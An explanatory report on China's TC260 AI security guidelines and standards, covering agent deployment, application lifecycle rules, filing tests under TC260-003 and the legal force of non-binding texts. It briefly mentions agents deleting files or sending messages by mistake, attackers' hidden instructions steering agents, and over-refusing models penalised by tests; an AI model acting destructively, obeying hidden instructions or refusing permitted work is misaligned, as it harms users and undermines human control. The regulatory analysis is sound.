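Suppose a retailer wants OpenClaw to answer customers' questions and compile figures from a sales dashboard. The assessment would identify the systems and data the agent could reach. Hardening would include taking the installation off the open internet and fixing known vulnerabilities. The retailer could then let the agent read the dashboard and send replies, but not change prices or run commands on the server. When the trial ended, staff would have to erase the program and the customer conversations and login details it had stored.

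Permission controls matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent that misunderstands a request may delete a file or send a message before anyone can stop it. Narrow permissions limit the damage whether the cause is a mistake by the model or an attacker's hidden instruction. They also make the agent less useful, since an agent that must ask before every step saves little time.

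#### The mandatory standard to come

Within a month of the guideline, the standards authority approved work on a mandatory national standard, *Basic security requirements for agent applications*. Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), a report first published by a telecommunications newspaper, gives the plan number as 20263116-Q-252 and lists China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency response centre as lead drafters. The project therefore went ahead despite the objections raised at TC260's spring meetings. Under the usual 24-month limit, the drafters have until about July 2028 to submit a text for approval.

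The guideline, which precedes this standard, is for those who deploy and use agents. The standard will cover agent products and services offered to the public, and is meant to give regulators requirements they can test. A company that runs an agent only for its own staff may therefore still need the guideline after the standard takes effect.

#### Agents that deal with other agents

An agent booking a trip may need to call an airline's software or pass part of the job to another agent. In June 2026 the authorities published seven national standards for such connections. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (2026) reports that they cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find one another, interact and use tools. At a meeting to promote the standards, an official of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for improvements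 to the supporting rules on safety and ethics.

On 29 July, TC260's secretariat published two draft guidelines, one on security requirements for interaction between agents and one on AI browsers. USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines Addressing AI Browser Security* (2026) lists browser providers, agent providers and tool providers as the audience. The June standards set out how agents connect, and the interaction guideline would add rules on connecting securely. The comment period ended on 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert, and neither draft appears to have become final by early December.

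TC260 covers agents at greater length in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a broad policy document on AI risks. In September 2026, it added a risk management framework for agents as an appendix to that document.

### Organisations that use AI

The January 2026 draft of general principles covers AI applications in every industry, from office chatbots to robots. It divides an application's life into seven stages: planning, design and development, verification, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuing evaluation, and retirement.

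The organisation makes most of the important decisions during planning. It first considers whether it needs the application, then identifies the risks and assigns the application to one of five levels: low, general, relatively large, major or particularly major. It also rates the AI security capability of every company that will build or run the application, and each rating must be at least as high as the application's risk level. If a hospital places a diagnostic system at level four but rates its supplier at three, the supplier has to improve or the hospital has to find another.

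TC260's draft relies on national standards for both halves of that comparison, but gives no number for either. A public draft of the standard for classifying AI applications by risk came only in July 2026, six months later. Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) describes a meeting of TC260's AI security working group on 18 July that was still discussing major national standards before public comment. In January, then, organisations had no national standard for applying the rule. They could turn to version 2.0 of TC260's governance framework, published in September 2025, which had an appendix that graded risks on five levels and considered an application's setting, intelligence and scale. The appendix gave general principles, so two organisations could still have placed the same system at different levels and demanded different things of their suppliers.

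The rules on responsibility and control depend less on the missing standards. The organisation names a "first responsible person" for the application's security and records major decisions, such as the choice of model and data sources, so that investigators can trace responsibility after a serious incident. Humans must keep final control, so planners must make it possible for a person to take over with one action, return the system to an earlier version, and shut it down in an emergency.

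A later clause covers the same emergency powers during operation, but it uses 应 ("shall") and 宜 ("should") side by side, so it is unclear whether the ability to shut down is required or recommended at that stage. For machines that interact with people, the draft calls for a shutdown control that is easy to operate by hand.

Under the guidelines, testing depends on what the system does. Developers of a content generator should test whether it blocks illegal or misleading output. Developers of a robot should check that it avoids unplanned collisions and does not shake violently or keep stalling. For a system that makes major decisions, they should test whether people can understand its reasoning and whether its decisions stay reliable when someone interferes with the input. If the results fall slightly short, developers should adjust the model and test again, but if they fall far short, developers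 should return to the design stage.

The deployment requirements depend on where the system runs. In a public cloud, the organisation should encrypt data and isolate the system from other customers. On a phone or other personal device, user data should in principle stay on the device. If the data must leave, the organisation should get the user's consent first and assess the effect on privacy.

After launch, the organisation repeats the safety tests every year. It also repeats them after a serious incident or a marked change in the system's use, intelligence or scale, and if the existing safeguards fail, it starts planning again. At retirement, the organisation gives users time to move to another service and then destroys the model files and data beyond recovery. It may archive a necessary minimum, but MLex's summary of the agents guideline does not include this exception.

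In one proposal that goes beyond ordinary security practice, the draft encourages organisations whose applications could endanger people to arrange unconditional aid in advance for victims of major accidents. The stated reason is that AI's opacity makes it hard to establish who was at fault. Victims would receive help at once, before fault was determined.

The draft refers to existing national standards for training data, data annotation, generative services and content labelling, and adds little to them. Its main contribution is to place them in a single sequence. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026.

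### Hospitals, schools and individual users

The general principles are the upper tier of a planned set of guidelines. An organisation would also have to follow the guideline for its own field. The secretariat published drafts for healthcare and education in June 2026, with comments due by 24 June.

In healthcare, the draft keeps doctors as the decision-makers, according to Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). Doctors must review and confirm any diagnosis or treatment plan that AI suggests, consider the patient's history and way of life, and not rely blindly on the system. Patients should be told how far AI is involved in their care, and they may refuse its use.

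The right to refuse gives patients a choice that the general principles do not offer. The duty to review is harder to ensure, because a doctor with a long queue may approve a plausible suggestion after a glance. A hospital can record the approval, but not how carefully the doctor considered the case.

Both sector drafts would serve in place of national standards for their fields. They do not appear to be final. The working group's July meeting also discussed rules for using AI safely in several industries.

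The guideline for individual users became final on 24 August 2026. According to USITO, it contains advice on safety awareness, safe use and personal conduct. This includes obtaining AI services through legitimate channels and remembering that the output may be inaccurate, biased or invented. The guideline sets no technical requirements for users and is not based on a national standard. The advice on channels is particularly useful for agents, since someone who installs a tampered copy may give an attacker access to a whole computer.

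## Do companies have to follow the guidelines?

Companies are not formally required to follow the guidelines. A practice guideline is neither law nor a national standard, and departing from one is not in itself an offence. China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal government rules to create administrative penalties, and the secretariat of a standards committee cannot issue any of these.

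The Cybersecurity Law, the main statute in the field, does not make the guidelines binding by referring to them either. Xi and Liu found that the version in force since January 2026 mentions standards in three articles: Article 11 on building and running networks, Article 24 on network products and services, and Article 25 on critical equipment and specialised security products. Each refers only to the "mandatory requirements" of national standards. Since 2020, every technical requirement in a mandatory national standard has had to be compulsory, so Xi and Liu take the phrase to mean mandatory standards as a whole. They count five of these among some 1,488 cybersecurity standards, so the law's references cover about 0.3% of the total.

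The percentage measures how many standards the law could reach and doesn't show how often officials apply them. Xi and Liu also consider Article 24 largely empty because they find no mandatory standard written for network products or services in general. This may be slightly overstated, since the labelling standard GB 45438-2025 is one of the five and applies to services.

Ministries' rules cite standards more freely. The 2007 rules on graded protection of information systems cite 16 standards, several of which are only recommended. A voluntary text can therefore become obligatory when a binding rule cites it. Xi and Liu want legislators to cite standards more often. Their proposal starts with national standards, uses local and group standards sparingly, and does not include practice guidelines.

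### Duties without a method

A guideline has the most influence when a regulation imposes a duty and no other document explains how to fulfil it. Such gaps are common. For example, according to Xi and Liu, the 2007 rules required companies to follow standards on grading, implementation and testing that the authorities did not publish until 2008, 2010 and 2012.

TC260's secretariat has openly used guidelines to fill gaps of this kind. In May 2023 it issued a guideline on assessing data security risks, and the accompanying notice explained that it was meant to carry out a requirement of the Data Security Law while work on the national standard continued. The labelling guideline that followed in August did the same for the Interim Measures.

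A company in this position may choose another method, but it must persuade an official that its method satisfies a vaguely worded duty. A company that followed the guideline can point to a text from the national standards committee, and the official has no competing text to cite against it. Following the guideline is therefore a low-cost way to reduce risk, but it is not a guarantee, because nothing in the Interim Measures treats compliance with a guideline as proof of compliance with the regulation.

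### TC260-003 and the filing of AI services

Regulators can also use a non-binding text when deciding whether a service may launch. The best-documented case is TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. It is not part of the guideline series, but it is formally no more binding than a guideline.

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. It does not specify what the assessment should contain. TC260-003 does, in considerable detail. It lists 31 risks, from incitement to subvert the state to breaches of privacy, and sets these tests:

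| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of them |
| Answers to test questions, checked by people, by keywords and by a classification model | 1,000 questions for each method | At least 90% free of them |
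| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test penalises a model that refuses everything to avoid trouble. Its questions must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups, gender and health.

The provider runs the tests itself or hires an outside assessor, and records for each clause whether the service conforms. If it does not, the provider may show that a different measure achieves the same effect, or explain how it plans to meet the requirement later. On paper, this is closer to "comply or explain" than to a fixed pass mark. Clauses worded as "should" rather than "shall", including the one recommending 2,000 questions for the main test bank, do not count towards the overall result. If the assessment is done in-house, the company's legal representative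 must sign the report, along with the people responsible for the assessment and for its legal part.

The evidence that regulators use the document is strong but partly indirect. Under Chapter 4, providers are to carry out the assessment and submit the report when they file. The Guangzhou government's filing guide does not name TC260-003 but requires a security assessment report, rules for annotating data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, all of which TC260-003 covers. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), a compliance handbook on filing, has much the same list.

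Officials also run their own tests. In the Guangzhou procedure, the company supplies test accounts with and without its extra content filters. The provincial internet regulator examines the documents and the model, and sends the file to the national regulator only if both pass. Otherwise, the company must revise the documents or adjust the model, then apply again.

A good score on the TC260 tests may not be enough to satisfy regulators. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* cites advice from NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, that provincial regulators often expect more than the written minimums. NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. NetEase has a commercial interest in making filing sound demanding, but its account is consistent with ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist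 Characteristics*, which describes the procedures as "poorly formalized and constantly changing". This uncertainty gives companies a reason to exceed the published figures.

Companies also have a financial incentive to complete a filing. The 2026 handbook lists dozens of local subsidies for those that do. Hangzhou offers up to 500,000 yuan, Beijing's economic development zone offers 1 million, and Shanghai's Xuhui district offers a single company up to 5 million in total.

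#### From technical document to national standard

TC260 soon began turning the document into a national standard, which became GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025, translated by CSET). According to its introduction, the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation. It is a recommended standard, so it is still voluntary unless something else makes it binding.

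When TC260-003 became a national standard, the main part kept the 90% minimum pass rate for generated content, but the other pass rates and the sample sizes moved to an appendix marked "for reference". TC260-003 had required providers to take measures such as suspending service after a user entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. The national standard lets each provider set the number. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

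The change of status may have made little difference to companies that were already filing, because they needed the regulator's approval under both texts and the regulator could ask for more than either text required.

### Labels and certificates

A regulation can also allow non-binding texts as a basis for its requirements by referring to "technical documents". The CAC and two ministries did this in the Cybersecurity Label Measures, issued on 2 April 2026 and in force since 1 July. The Measures create a label of one to three stars for internet-connected products. For each type of product, the authorities publish rules that specify the "national standard or technical document" to use, and the label shows its number.

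Makers can choose whether to join the labelling scheme, but those that join must meet its requirements. A product must pass tests before it can carry the label, and a three-star product must also withstand simulated attacks by an outside laboratory. If a product's security does not match its label, the registration body must cancel the registration and announce the cancellation. A maker that forges a label cannot register products for a year and may face penalties under the Cybersecurity Law.

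Consumer cameras were to be the first products in the scheme, tested against the secretariat's draft guideline of March 2026. SESEC reports that the national standard proposed on the same subject would have three levels to match the stars. The Measures do not mention practice guidelines by name, but their term "technical document" is broad enough to include them. The Measures also appoint CESI, the institute that houses the secretariat, to register the labels. CESI would therefore organise the writing of the requirements and register the products that meet them, though laboratories do the testing.

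Companies had to meet one of the guidelines if they wanted certification to transfer personal data abroad. Certification is one of several routes that the Personal Information Protection Law allows for such transfers. In their *Implementation Rules for Personal Information Protection Certification* (2022), the State Administration for Market Regulation and the CAC required every applicant to meet a recommended national standard, GB/T 35273, and required those transferring data abroad to meet guideline TC260-PG-20222A as well.

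Here an official rule cited a guideline by number and made compliance with it a condition of approval. A company could still avoid the guideline by using another legal route, such as the standard contract if its transfer qualified, but it had to follow the guideline to get the certificate.

### Do such texts create new rules?

SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) makes the clearest case that companies do not have to follow the guidelines. It covers TC260-005, a technical document on the ethics of AI applications that the committee published on 19 May 2026. SESEC writes that the document "does not create new rules" but builds on existing law and common industry practice. It is meant to help companies, especially smaller ones, reduce their compliance risks.

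This is SESEC's judgement, not a statement by the committee. In the official interpretation, which SESEC translated, TC260 (2026) sets out nine principles, such as fairness, privacy and human control, and notes that the applicable laws govern matters like personal information and intellectual property. The committee also suggests that regulators may use the document as a reference, so it could influence how they apply the law without changing it.

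SESEC's description fits TC260-005 better than TC260-003, because TC260-005's broad principles leave companies plenty of choice. Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build services) from lawful sources. TC260-003 went further and told providers that build on another company's model to use one already filed with the regulator. Bit Wise reports that some readers took this as a ban on foreign models such as Llama 3, while some Chinese lawyers thought a provider could still win approval after enough further training of the model.

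TC260 dropped the clause from the draft national standard less than three months later, and the final standard also omits it. It is unclear how strictly regulators applied the clause in the meantime, but on its face it was a new condition introduced by a technical document.

Jia Kai, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, writes in a policy brief for a Tsinghua University research centre that TC260-003 is not compulsory and that its effect depends on how regulators, companies and assessors use it. Jia, whose name also appears among the document's drafters, warns against treating it as a rigid framework for regulators or companies, and sees it as a starting point from which both can learn how to assess AI.

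Much of the disagreement comes from treating all these texts alike. When a company needs approval to launch a service or obtain a certificate, it has little bargaining power, so a text that officials consult will bind it in practice. The guideline on agents is not tied to any such approval, so a company can ignore it at much less risk, at least until something goes wrong.

### Two weeks to comment

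Some guidelines have practical force, which makes their short comment periods harder to defend. Two weeks may be enough for Huawei or Alibaba, which help draft many of these texts, but a small developer or a foreign company may need that long just to translate a draft and find out whether its product can comply.

One reply is that a guideline is provisional and a longer consultation follows if it becomes a national standard. This happened with TC260-003. The draft standard was open for comment until 22 July 2024, about two months after its release, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). But Bit Wise found that the draft largely repeated TC260-003, so by the time companies had a full consultation, the structure they were commenting on was already in use. Some guidelines never become national standards.

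The secretariat made a better argument in its May 2023 notice, where it suggested that good experience from using the guideline could contribute to the national standard. Companies may learn more from applying a method for a year than from reading a draft for two months, particularly when the technology is new. The objections to an early mandatory standard on agents support this. But the argument depends on the secretariat being willing to change a text that works badly, and it does not help a company that has already paid to comply.

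### What could a regulator cite?

To penalise a company, the regulator needs a legal duty that the company breached and a penalty set by law. Article 21 of the Interim Measures sets out penalties for breaches of the Measures themselves. Officials first apply existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty, officials may warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

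Private gatekeepers such as app stores also tend to cite regulations. According to lawyers at the firm Han Kun, a leading app store cited licensing requirements and the Deep Synthesis Provisions in its notice when it removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023. The labelling guideline did not exist yet, so this case doesn't show whether the store would have cited it.

If a company had offered the public an image generator in September 2023 and put no label on the pictures, the regulator could have penalised it without relying on the guideline. Article 12 of the Interim Measures requires labels in line with the Deep Synthesis Provisions, and Article 21 provides for penalties.

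The guideline would matter if the company had added a notice only 12 pixels high, because an official could cite the 20-pixel minimum as evidence that the notice was too small to serve its purpose. The company could answer that the guideline was optional and that users could still read the notice. The case against the company for omitting a watermark would be even weaker if the file carried another kind of hidden label.

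By September 2025 the company would have had much less room to argue. The regulator could cite the Labelling Measures, which require labels, and GB 45438-2025, which specifies how to apply them. The 12-pixel notice and a file without the required metadata would both now fail compulsory minimum requirements. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* says such standards have authority "almost equivalent to law". The secretariat's guidelines on where to store the metadata would still be optional. If the company included all the required fields but put them in an unusual part of the file, the regulator would have to show a breach of the standard itself.

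In July 2026, the retailer that uses an agent to answer customers and read its sales dashboard would not be punishable simply for skipping the security assessment in the agent guideline. The mandatory standard on agents was still only a project. If the retailer used the agent purely for internal work, even the Interim Measures would not apply, because Article 2 excludes organisations that do not offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China.

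The part of the retailer's agent that talks to customers would probably fall under the Interim Measures, including their rules on protecting what users type. If the agent leaked customers' details, the regulator could also apply the Personal Information Protection Law and the Cybersecurity Law. It might then use the guideline to argue that the retailer had neglected well-known precautions, such as limiting the agent's permissions. Even without a leak, a business partner could make the guideline binding on the retailer by writing it into a contract.
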